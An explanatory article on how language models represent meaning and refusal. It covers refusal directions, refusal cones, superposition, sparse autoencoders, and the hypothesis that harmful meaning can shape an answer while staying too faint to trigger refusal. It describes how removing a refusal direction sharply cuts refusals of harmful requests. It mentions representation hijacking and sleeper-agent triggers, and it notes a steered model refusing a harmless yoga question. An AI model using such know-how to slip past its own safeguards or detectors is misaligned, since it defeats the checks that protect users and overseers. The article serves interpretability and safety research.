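# Superposition and why a language model may use harmful meaning without triggering its safeguards

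## How a language model represents meaning and comes to refuse

Large language models are neural networks that produce text piece by piece, and the companies that offer them as chat assistants train them to refuse harmful requests. Sometimes a model answers such a request anyway, and the answer is specific enough to show that the harmful meaning was present in the computation. One of several competing explanations is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Because the features overlap, a harmful meaning might be strong enough to shape the answer but too faint, or too mixed with harmless meaning, to trigger a refusal.

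### From tokens to meanings

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token the model looks up a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Most chat models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer does two things. Attention brings in information from other tokens. A small feed-forward network (the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) then transforms the vector at each position by itself. Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the mechanisms inside models. The state of a token after layer $\ell$ is therefore its starting vector $h_0$ plus everything the layers have written so far:

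$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

This running sum is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it, so it is the obvious place to look for anything that one part of the model passes to another. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a probability for each possible next token. Attention in these models lets the vector at each token draw on earlier text but not later text.

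The word "bank" shows how the layers use context to separate a word's senses. The vocabulary holds one vector for "bank", whichever sense the writer has in mind. On one classical account of word meaning, which *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) sets out, that vector is roughly an average of the vectors that the separate senses would have, weighted by how common each sense is. The layers then use the preceding text to compute a new vector for each occurrence. *ICA Lens* (2026) follows four occurrences of "bank" in one short paragraph through GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The financial and river senses start from a shared state and separate over the layers, and the later layers contain components for finance, companies and investment. One of the four occurrences comes right after "Maya stopped at the", before the mentions of a cheque and cash that settle its meaning. Those later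 words cannot affect the vector for that occurrence, however many layers the model has, so the model can resolve the sense only at later tokens.

A word's sense does not always become clearer in deeper layers. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) scores how closely a word's vector is still tied to the word itself rather than to its sense. In GPT-2, the score falls from 0.74 at the input to 0.29 at the last of twelve layers. In LLaMA-2-13B, which has forty layers, it falls from 0.91 to 0.26 by layer 10, then rises to 0.48 at layer 20.

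*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) found that, in three models, the vectors of one word in two different contexts moved apart through the early and middle layers and then partly came back together in the late ones, while the models' predictions of what comes next kept diverging to the end. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) summarizes this work, listing the models as GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B and noting that interventions on the layers confirmed the pattern. Two vectors can therefore be similar and still lead to different outputs, so a researcher who compares meanings at a single late layer can miss a difference that the output depends on.

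### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this is about chemistry". Much of the research on refusal assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction, a line in the space of the network's activations (the numbers inside the running model). If that holds, an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions $\phi_i$, each multiplied by the strength $\alpha_i$ with which the feature is present:

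$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

The sum can have more terms than there are dimensions. This is called superposition, and it means that some of the directions must overlap.

Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of this assumption, in which every concept is best described by a direction, from a weak version, in which only some are. The weak version is well supported. Simple linear classifiers can read many properties from activations, and adding a direction to the activations often changes behaviour in the expected way. The strong version has counterexamples, including features that occupy curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces. The survey treats the assumption as a useful approximation, and most results on refusal depend on it being at least a useful approximation.

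Researchers compare directions by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine very close to 0, so even 0.25 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

### Tools that read and tools that intervene

Suppose two sets of prompts, A and B, differ in one property. The cheapest way to find a direction for it is to run the model on both sets, average the activations over each, and subtract. This is the difference of means:

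$$r = \mu_A - \mu_B$$

To see how strongly a new activation $h$ carries the property, one projects it onto that direction, with $\hat{r}$ standing for $r$ scaled to length one:

$$s = \hat{r}^{\top} h$$

If A holds harmful requests and B harmless ones, $s$ is a harm reading.

A probe reaches the same kind of measurement by training. Researchers take activations with known labels and fit a simple classifier, where $W$ and $b$ are the learned numbers and $g$ turns the result into a probability:

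$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

For a yes-or-no property, $W$ is a single direction, but it need not be the difference of means. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared the two directions in one model, on questions that the model either declined or answered wrongly. The difference of means had 96% of its length in the plane where the activations vary most, while the probe's direction had only 47%. They differ because subtracting the means gives the direction between the centres of the two groups, whereas a probe discounts directions along which the examples scatter widely. The refusal direction found in a model therefore depends partly on the method used to find it.

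Projections and probes can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues list the ways a probe can mislead: it may detect something that only correlates with the property, later layers may not use the information it detects, and a complicated probe may find a pattern in noise. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. Another is to remove surface cues. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) matched harmful and harmless prompts for wording and sentence structure. A classifier that used only surface features ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, while a probe on the model's activations did so 99% of the time. The probe was therefore detecting content, but this result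 does not show whether the model acted on that content.

To find out, one has to change the activations and watch the behaviour. Steering adds a chosen direction $v$ with some strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

$$h' = h - (\hat{v}^{\top} h)\,\hat{v}$$

If ablating a sentiment direction makes a model classify film reviews less accurately, the model was using information along that direction. The model may have been using it even if accuracy doesn't drop, because the same information may also be represented elsewhere in the model.

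Activation patching copies an activation $\tilde{h}_S$ from one run of the model into the same place $S$ in another run, and measures the change in some score $M$ of the output:

$$\Delta = M(x) - M\!\left(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]}\right)$$

All three interventions give evidence about use, but the evidence is not equally good. Steering can push an activation to a value it would never reach on its own, and the effect may run through a pathway the model does not normally use. Patching inserts a state that the model produced from a real input, so it is usually the better test of what a model does with its own internal signals. However, the experimenter still has to guess the right layer and token.

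Bosco and Srinivasan mainly studied Falcon-Mamba-7B, a non-transformer that passes information along through a recurrent state instead of attention. Their probe's direction detected harm very well, but amplifying it did not control refusal. Amplifying the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts, at the same kind of site, did control refusal. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, however, the probe's direction did move wrongly answered questions toward refusal-like states, so each direction has to be tested separately.

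### The single refusal direction

By early 2024, researchers had found directions for sentiment, truth, humour and many other properties. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked whether refusal had one too. They ran 13 openly available chat models, from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions each. A chat model's template places a few tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply. The team computed the difference of means at each of those tokens and at every layer, because a decision about how to respond should be visible there. This gave many candidate directions for each model, and the team kept the one that best switched refusal on and off while disturbing other behaviour least.

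Adding the chosen direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused a request for three health benefits of yoga with the explanation that the information "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. These results made such an impression because they held across five model families and two styles of safety training. A behaviour that companies had spent many rounds of training to instil appeared to depend on one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions.

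Arditi and colleagues claimed less than their title suggests. They called the work an existence proof, said their method of extracting the direction was probably not optimal, and left open what the direction means. It might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. They could not tell which from their data, because the model refused almost all the harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones, so comparing the two sets captures both differences at once. Researchers later investigated whether harm and refusal have separate directions. Barez and colleagues add that a direction can switch refusal on and off without being the only one that does, and without capturing everything about how the model represents refusal.

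### Cones, categories and languages

It was not the only one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, stopped relying on averages and searched for directions by gradient descent, the same step-by-step optimisation that trains networks. They required that the probability of refusal rise steadily as more of the direction was added, and that removing the direction leave the model's behaviour on harmless prompts as it was. They then looked for whole regions that met the requirement. Such a region is a cone, the set of all combinations of some basis directions $b_i$ with no negative weights:

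$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

Every model tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families had cones of up to five dimensions. Larger Qwen 2.5 models supported cones with more dimensions.

The basis directions are at right angles to each other, but Wollschläger and colleagues showed that this does not make them independent mechanisms. If $r$ and $v$ are at right angles, removing $v$ from an activation leaves the reading along $r$ unchanged at that layer. But the next layers are not linear, and in practice removing one direction early on weakened the other later. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either leaves the reading along the other unchanged at every layer. Even under this stricter standard, they found several directions that control refusal. Changes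 to the prompt alone could move the model's activations along one of them, so real text can affect at least that one. They note that they optimised every direction toward the same target responses, which may have kept the search from finding mechanisms that differ more.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared refusals made for different reasons. Models decline dangerous requests, but also requests that are incomplete, that exceed their abilities, or that treat them as if they had a body. The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction for each of eleven categories of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though some pairs were close to a right angle, and the directions for the safety categories grouped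 together.

Those middling cosines are weak evidence of a shared "refusal" component, because ten of the eleven directions subtract the same average over benign prompts. If two refusal averages and the benign average formed an equilateral triangle, the cosine between the two directions would be exactly 0.5 with no shared component at all. Steering provides better evidence. On a test set designed so that the unsteered models refused half of the harmful and half of the benign prompts, adding any of the eleven directions to Gemma pushed both rates above 90%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as one control knob and differ mainly in how the model words its refusal. I would put it more weakly, because a model that refuses almost everything leaves little room for the directions to differ. There was also an exception in Qwen-7B-Chat, where the direction for incomplete requests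 left the refusal rates at 50% and 47%, about where they began.

Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into a large set of features, few of them active at once. They found a small core of features that fire across all kinds of refusal, plus a long tail of features tied to particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers. Consistent with this, the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the incomplete, unsupported and similar requests after the safety direction was removed, so those refusals depend partly on something other than that direction.

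Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested the claim about wording while holding the decision to refuse fixed. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, they fitted one direction for harmful requests and another for questions about the model itself, such as requests to reveal its instructions. The two directions lie about 75 degrees apart. When they added the difference of means for harmful requests on questions of the second kind, which the model already refused, it still refused but used more words about danger and illegality. These rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per hundred tokens, compared with at most 2.2 when they added random directions of the same size. The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect. The study is small, with ten prompts per condition, and ten fitting prompts cannot determine a direction precisely in 3,584 dimensions, but the random controls make the result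 credible. Khindkar and Povarova interpret the direction found by Arditi and colleagues as a blend of several components, which would explain why it works so broadly.

Other studies compare refusals that have different causes, or refusals of requests in different languages. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety, using 213 matched sets of four prompts in six models. At every layer, the two kinds of refused prompt resembled each other less than their matched controls did, so a common prompt template cannot explain whatever the refusals share. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the Belarusian refusal direction is close to the English one, while the Bashkir direction is nearly perpendicular to it (cosine about −0.01). This cosine was measured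 at layer 30, where the English direction is taken. Across all layers, the Bashkir signal peaks later, at around layers 35 to 40, so part of the apparent difference in direction may come from the difference in where the signals peak.

Bosco and Srinivasan report that a harm probe from a transformer still worked in Falcon-Mamba when carried across by only a rotation, which can turn a space but not reshape it. A refusal direction carried across by a fitted linear map also still controlled refusal there. Different architectures seem to learn similar representations of harm and refusal, even though a single model holds several versions of them.

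When a model answers a harmful request instead of refusing, a low reading along one refusal direction at one layer does not prove that it had no refusal signal. The signal may lie along another direction in the cone of refusal directions, or appear some layers later.

### Safeguards outside the model's own refusal

Refusal is only one possible check against harmful answers. A developer can also run a separate classifier over the text, such as Llama Guard 2, which Meta fine-tuned to detect harmful content and which Arditi and colleagues used to score their models' replies. Another option is to attach a probe to the model's activations and act on its output. Barez and colleagues describe work on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. In that work, a simple linear detector distinguished inputs containing the trigger from ordinary ones with a score above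 99%, on a scale where 50% is chance. Such a detector can work even if the model itself does not use the information that the detector relies on.

Bosco and Srinivasan compared the two kinds of safeguard. When a probe flagged a prompt as harmful, the system either strengthened the model's refusal direction or returned a fixed refusal message without steering the model. Both methods protected equally well, so nearly all the protection came from detecting the harmful prompt, and the model's own refusal mechanism added nothing. By contrast, most experiments on refusal directions study a bare model with no outside classifier or probe, so the failures they find are in the model's internal refusal and not necessarily in a deployed product.

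## How superposition lets many features share the same directions

A reading along the harm direction measures harm alone only if nothing else in the activation has a component along that direction. Superposition can break this condition. A layer with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more features than that, some of their directions overlap, and the reading for one feature changes when another is present.

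*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, traces the modern form of this idea to research on word embeddings. Interest grew because single neurons were hard to interpret. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. A network with more features than neurons would have to contain such neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out to demonstrate superposition in a network small enough to inspect completely.

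### The toy network

Nobody knows in advance what features a real model has, so Elhage and colleagues used synthetic ones. Each input to their network is a list $z$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A feature with a high $S$ is sparse, meaning it rarely occurs, just as a particular person or chemical compound rarely comes up in text. Each feature also has an importance $I_i$, the weight that training gives to errors on it.

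The network compresses the $n$ features into $m$ dimensions, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then reconstructs them:

$$h = Wz, \qquad \hat{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the compressed activation, and column $w_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The bias $b$ moves each reading up or down before that happens. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by importance:

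$$L = \sum_{z}\sum_i I_i\,(z_i-\hat{z}_i)^2$$

Without the ReLU, the network gives the $m$ most important features perpendicular directions and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, the number it stores also depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored two and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

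The loss explains the difference. For the network without a ReLU, it behaves approximately like this:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(w_j\cdot w_i)^2$$

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from overlap. In this linear network, storing an extra feature never reduces the first sum by more than its overlaps add to the second. The ReLU changes the second sum. Suppose one feature is active and it overlaps negatively with an absent one. The absent feature then gets a negative reading, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the overlap adds no loss. A slightly negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps, but it also weakens the readings of features that are present. If features are sparse enough, they seldom occur together, so the loss depends mostly on cases with one active feature, where overlap adds little.

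### The phase change

The smallest example has two features and one dimension. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through it in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, with each feature either 0 or 1 and active with probability $p$. The network could store the first feature and always report the second as absent, which gives an expected error of $p$. It could instead store both features in opposite directions on one line, as $h = z_1 - z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the features' values. A positive $h$ means the first feature is active, and a negative $h$ means the second is. The network errs only when both are active, because they cancel and it reports neither. The expected error of this scheme is $2p^2$, which is lower than $p$ whenever $p$ is below one half, and fifty times lower at $p = 0.01$.

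Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity of the two features and made the second between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. In each trained network, the second feature was either missing, shared the dimension with the first, or had the dimension to itself. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp because the loss curves of two arrangements cross as sparsity or importance changes, and the best solution jumps from one to the other. They describe superposition as a phase change because of this jump, which resembles water freezing at a particular temperature.

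Outside researchers repeated these experiments before publication. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, reproduced the phase diagrams but found that they look quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the bias, and found one more arrangement, in which the directions of two important and common features can nearly coincide, so the network confuses them. The basic effect is therefore well supported, but the conditions for it depend on details of the network.

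### Regular shapes

To see how larger numbers of features arrange themselves, Elhage and colleagues compressed 400 equally important features into 30 dimensions. They measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{w}_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

The hat marks a direction scaled to length one. A feature that overlaps with no other feature scores 1. Each member of an opposite pair scores $1/(1+1)$, or one half. The scores clustered at a few fractions in the range from 0 to 1, each corresponding to a regular shape. Triangles put three features in two dimensions (2/3 each), tetrahedra put four in three (3/4), and pentagons put five in two (2/5). The shapes lie in separate subspaces at right angles to each other, so a feature interferes only with the others in its own shape. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this regular geometry was at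 least partly specific to their toy network.

Real features are not independent, and how often they occur together affects the directions they get. When two features always occurred together, the toy network gave them perpendicular directions if it had room. With less room it put them side by side, and with even less it merged them into one direction and could no longer distinguish them. It gave opposite directions to features that never occurred together. This saves space by relying on the two features staying apart, as they did in the training data, so they will cancel if an input contains both.

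### From the toy network to real models

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", though they expected superposition itself to carry over and were much less sure about the geometric shapes that features formed. Their argument for superposition in real models rests on resemblances between those models and their toy networks. Some of the toy networks had both neurons that respond to one feature and polysemantic neurons, which respond to several, as real layers do. Sparser features also produced more polysemantic neurons. Similarly, in InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of polysemantic neurons grows with depth, as features become more specific and probably rarer. Neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are extremely polysemantic, which would make sense if that layer separates rare senses of a token, such as "die" in English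 and in German. These matches are reasonable, but researchers already knew most of these facts when they built the theory, and all of them concern neurons.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also tested whether a network can compute with overlapping features as well as store them. A network was trained to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. Without sharing, each absolute value takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse, each neuron helped compute many features, and the network produced useful approximations.

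Later experiments show that such results are easy to misread. Shi and colleagues recount that Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features and got a lower error than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features into one another's targets, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. A third team removed the mixing and penalised large errors more heavily than the usual squared error does. The features in their network did share neurons, and each feature used five to seven of them. Training can therefore produce computation on overlapping features, depending on the loss.

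Elhage and colleagues left open whether a statistical test could detect superposition, how rare and important the features of real models are, and whether superposition would fade in larger models. They also warned that activations can look similar because unrelated features have overlapping directions. A researcher who checks a prompt for deception by comparing its activation with those from known deceptive examples might therefore find a similarity when no deception is present.

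### Reading one feature among many

The size of this error follows from a short calculation. Let every direction have length one. Projecting the activation $h = Wz = \sum_j z_j w_j$ onto the direction of feature $i$ gives

$$w_i^{\top}h = z_i + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)$$

The first term is the true strength of feature $i$. The sum is the interference from the other active features. Each contributes its own strength times its overlap with feature $i$, measured as the cosine between their directions. A positive overlap raises the reading, and a negative one lowers it.

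Take three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, so that every overlap is −0.5.

| Strengths of the three features | Readings | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the raw readings for the other two are negative when they should be zero, and the ReLU sets them to zero. When two features are active at full strength, the ReLU still removes the false reading for the absent feature, but it can't correct the interference between the two active ones, which lowers each of their readings to 0.5. A detector with a threshold of 0.75 would catch either feature alone but miss both when they occur together. In the third row, the weaker feature's reading is zero, which happens whenever it has less than half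 the strength of the other active feature.

The weaker feature is still in the activation. A decoder designed for at most two active features can recover both strengths exactly, because every point in the plane lies between just one pair of neighbouring directions. The only case that no decoder can recover is the one where all the features are active, because its activation is identical to that of an empty input. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about the two opposite features on one line. The best linear decoder explains half the variance of each feature, however sparse they are, while a decoder with a ReLU explains nearly all of it as the features become rarer. A low score on a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that a feature is absent.

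The second example is closer to the scale of a language model. Choose feature directions at random in 4,096 dimensions. The overlap between two of them averages zero, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016. If 50 other features are active at strength one, their contributions partly cancel, because some overlaps are positive and some negative. The variances add up, and the typical interference is

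$$\sqrt{\frac{50}{4096}} \approx 0.11$$

A feature present at full strength is easy to detect against this noise. With a threshold of 0.5, about three in every million absent features would be falsely detected. A feature with a strength of 0.1 is harder to detect, since its reading would be negative about 18% of the time. Averaging reduces the noise if the other features vary from prompt to prompt. Over 128 prompts, the number Arditi and colleagues used to find refusal directions, the noise falls to about 0.01. A researcher can therefore find a direction accurately from averages even though the reading on any single prompt is much noisier.

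Training cannot bring the average squared overlap much below that of random directions. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of $n(n-m)/m$ on the sum of squared overlaps between $n$ directions of length one in $m$ dimensions. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the smallest possible average is less than half a percent below the random value. Training can, however, change which features overlap. If it separates features that often occur together, as in the toy network, ordinary text will produce less interference than the random estimate, and unusual combinations may produce more. The signs of the overlaps matter too. If all 50 typical overlaps were positive, they would add up to 50/64, or 0.78, and an absent feature would look almost fully present. Adversarial inputs to the toy network exploited this kind of build-up.

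### How many features a layer can hold

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the assumption that a model stores features as directions from the assumption that a linear probe can read them back. Researchers often treat the two as one. A probe need not point along its feature's own direction. If the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, a probe for "cat" that is at right angles to the "happy" direction still reads "cat" without interference from "happy". Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's probe and the other features' storage directions. This is one reason a trained probe and a difference of means can point in different directions. When there are more features than dimensions, though, the probes can't all be at right angles to every other feature's direction.

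Garg and colleagues then ask how wide a layer must be for linear probes to read every feature accurately, whichever $k$ features are active. The required width grows roughly as $k^2$, but only as the logarithm of the number of stored features. A layer can therefore store very many features, but doubling the number active at once requires about four times the width. With more powerful decoding methods, the required width grows only about as fast as $k$. Adding a bias and an activation function to each probe does not reduce the required width to that level.

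The $k^2$ comes from guarding against the worst case, in which $k$ overlaps of size $1/\sqrt{m}$ all have the same sign and add up to $k/\sqrt{m}$. Typically they partly cancel and add up to $\sqrt{k/m}$. Keeping the worst-case error at 0.11 with 50 active features would take roughly 200,000 dimensions by this estimate, fifty times as many as in the random example, even before the logarithmic factor. Readings from a layer of 4,096 dimensions could therefore be accurate on nearly all text but wrong for particular combinations of features.

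### Recovering the features with sparse autoencoders

In the toy network, Elhage and colleagues knew the directions because they could inspect $W$. In a language model researchers have to estimate them, and according to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the toy results helped set off the effort to do so with dictionary learning. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation $h$, computes strengths for a large set of candidate features, and rebuilds the activation from them:

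$$\hat{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}\hat{z}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ are the estimated feature directions. There are several times more of them than dimensions, and in the largest studies there are millions. Training minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total strength of the active features:

$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |\hat{z}_i|$$

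The penalty pushes the autoencoder to represent each activation with few features. Researchers then label each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly. Barez and colleagues report that many of these features are much easier to interpret than neurons, and that changing some of them alters the model's behaviour in the expected way.

The sparsity that makes an autoencoder's features readable also hides weak ones, which can include faint harmful meaning. For a single feature of true strength $z$, the estimate $\hat{z}$ that minimises $(z-\hat{z})^2 + \lambda\hat{z}$ is $z - \lambda/2$, so the penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate every feature and set any feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ to zero. Newer designs avoid the underestimate. The top-$k$ autoencoder, for example, keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each activation, often between 32 and 150, and sets the rest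 to zero. A harm feature that ranks just below the cutoff disappears from the output, although later layers of the model may still respond to it.

Barez and colleagues describe further failures. In absorption, a general feature does not activate because a more specific one has taken over part of its direction. A feature for words that start with S may fail to activate on "short" because the autoencoder has a separate feature for "short". In the same way, a general feature for danger could fail to activate on a dangerous subject that has its own feature. In splitting, one feature of a small autoencoder becomes several in a larger one. This can be useful, as when a vague "bank" feature divides into investment banks and river banks, but it makes the number of features depend on the size of the autoencoder. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50% of the features can also be dead, meaning they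 almost never activate.

The results also vary from run to run. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. Frequent, clear features tend to reappear, while rare ones, which are likely to include the features for specific kinds of harm, tend to change. One reason is that when directions overlap strongly, several different combinations of features can produce the same activation. A good reconstruction therefore does not show that the autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

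Even a good reconstruction leaves out information that the model uses. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained an autoencoder with 50,000 features on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, and it explained 86.4% of the variance. Replacing the real activations with the reconstructions changed the model's predictions about three times as much as random errors of the same size did. An earlier test by Gurnee found a factor of 2 to 4.5. The missing information could include a safety signal.

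### Whether language models really use superposition

Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons inspired the hypothesis but are weak evidence for it. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample in which two features lie along perpendicular directions, each rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Each neuron responds to both features, even though the features do not overlap. Similarly, an activation can be a mixed representation without superposition if it carries two meanings of a word along perpendicular directions. In the residual stream, where most research on refusal takes place, individual coordinates have no special role, so their responses provide little evidence about whether features overlap.

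Polysemantic neurons can also form by accident, without the shortage of space that drives superposition in the toy network. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Random starting weights sometimes placed several features on one neuron, and training with noise or a sparsity penalty kept them there.

Success with sparse autoencoders does not show that a model uses superposition either, because these methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who trained autoencoders while keeping their directions close to random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. An older study by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the texts that most strongly activate a random direction form a coherent pattern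 about as often as those that most strongly activate a real neuron. A convincing label for a feature is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that feature.

The best reply to these objections is that language models seem to need far more features than the few thousand dimensions of their layers. They can write about a huge number of people, places and ideas, and Elhage and colleagues point out that they even know about people who are mentioned less than once in a million tokens. If each of these has its own feature direction, some directions must overlap, because there are more of them than dimensions. But a model might instead represent an obscure chemist as a combination of common features, such as a profession, a country and a century, and then it would need fewer directions. We can't get the true number of features from sparse autoencoders, because feature splitting and duplicates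 inflate the count.

Real models also provide some quantitative evidence. Using a toy model with strong superposition, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted that loss should fall in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the width. Across openly available language models, they measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the predicted 1. Shi and colleagues caution that this analysis treats tokens as the features and looks only at the output layer. Overlap is expected there because a vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the layer has dimensions. The analysis does not cover the middle layers, where researchers usually look for representations of harm and refusal.

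Claflin's more basic objection is that activations are not simply sums of features. "Surprise" with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" suggests dread, and a plain sum has no term for what the combination adds. On this view, some of what looks like interference is information about how features combine. To test this, Claflin added a second component to the autoencoder that used weighted sums and products of the features to predict what the autoencoder had missed, which reduced the error by 23.4%.

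The details favour the linear account more than Claflin's. The weighted sums contributed 95.5% of the improvement and the products 4.5%. The linear account already assumes weighted sums of features, so most of the gain shows that the first autoencoder was imperfect, and Claflin grants that a much larger one might have captured some of it. In a second version, with all parts trained together, the sums alone cut the disturbance to the model's predictions by 50.9%, and adding the products raised this only to 51.9%. Claflin replies that the products, when used alone, account for about a sixth of that improvement with only 3% of the parameters. The products may well capture something real, but the main behavioural evidence is one interaction between formality and emotion, for one feature selected from 7,500, with a p-value of 0.027.

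The evidence is firmer for the curved features that count against the strong version of the linear account. But superposition among a particular set of features only requires those features to be directions, and given the steering results, treating refusal as a direction is a fair approximation.

Interference can therefore explain missed refusals without the full superposition hypothesis. The explanation requires only that the harm direction overlap with other features active in the same prompt, and that these overlaps be large enough to change the harm reading. The general theory does not give the size of the overlaps. In the random example, each overlap is about 0.016, and 50 of them together rarely hide a strong signal. But a single harmless feature with a cosine of −0.25 to the harm direction and a strength of 2 would lower the harm reading by 0.5.

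## The view that harmful meaning can be strong enough to answer from but too weak to refuse

A harmful meaning might also escape refusal because it is weak. On this view, an ambiguous word or request produces a single vector that carries both meanings. As the layers work through the context, the harmful meaning grows while part of the harmless one remains. In some mixtures, the harmful meaning is strong enough to decide what the answer is about but too weak to trigger a refusal. After seeing refusals become more frequent as the harmful meaning grew stronger, Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025) proposed this explanation in *In-Context Representation Hijacking*, along with a rival one in which the safety check runs before the harmful meaning has formed.

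The explanation works only if the vector contains a mixture of meanings and the model needs less of the harmful meaning to answer than to refuse. There is decent indirect evidence for mixtures. The second condition is harder to establish, and without it a mixture would not explain missed refusals.

### Two senses of "superposition"

People often call such a mixture a superposition of meanings. This can cause confusion, because superposition in the strict sense means that a whole layer stores more features than it has dimensions, while the mixture occurs in one activation on one input.

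Mixing and superposition can occur separately. Two meanings can mix along perpendicular directions, and a layer that stores a million features along overlapping directions could receive an input that activates only one of them.

Superposition has a different meaning in physics. The weights in a quantum superposition are complex numbers whose phases affect what a measurement finds. A language model mixes two meanings by plain addition, and *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* points out that ordinary word vectors have no such phases.

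### Word senses as sums of vectors

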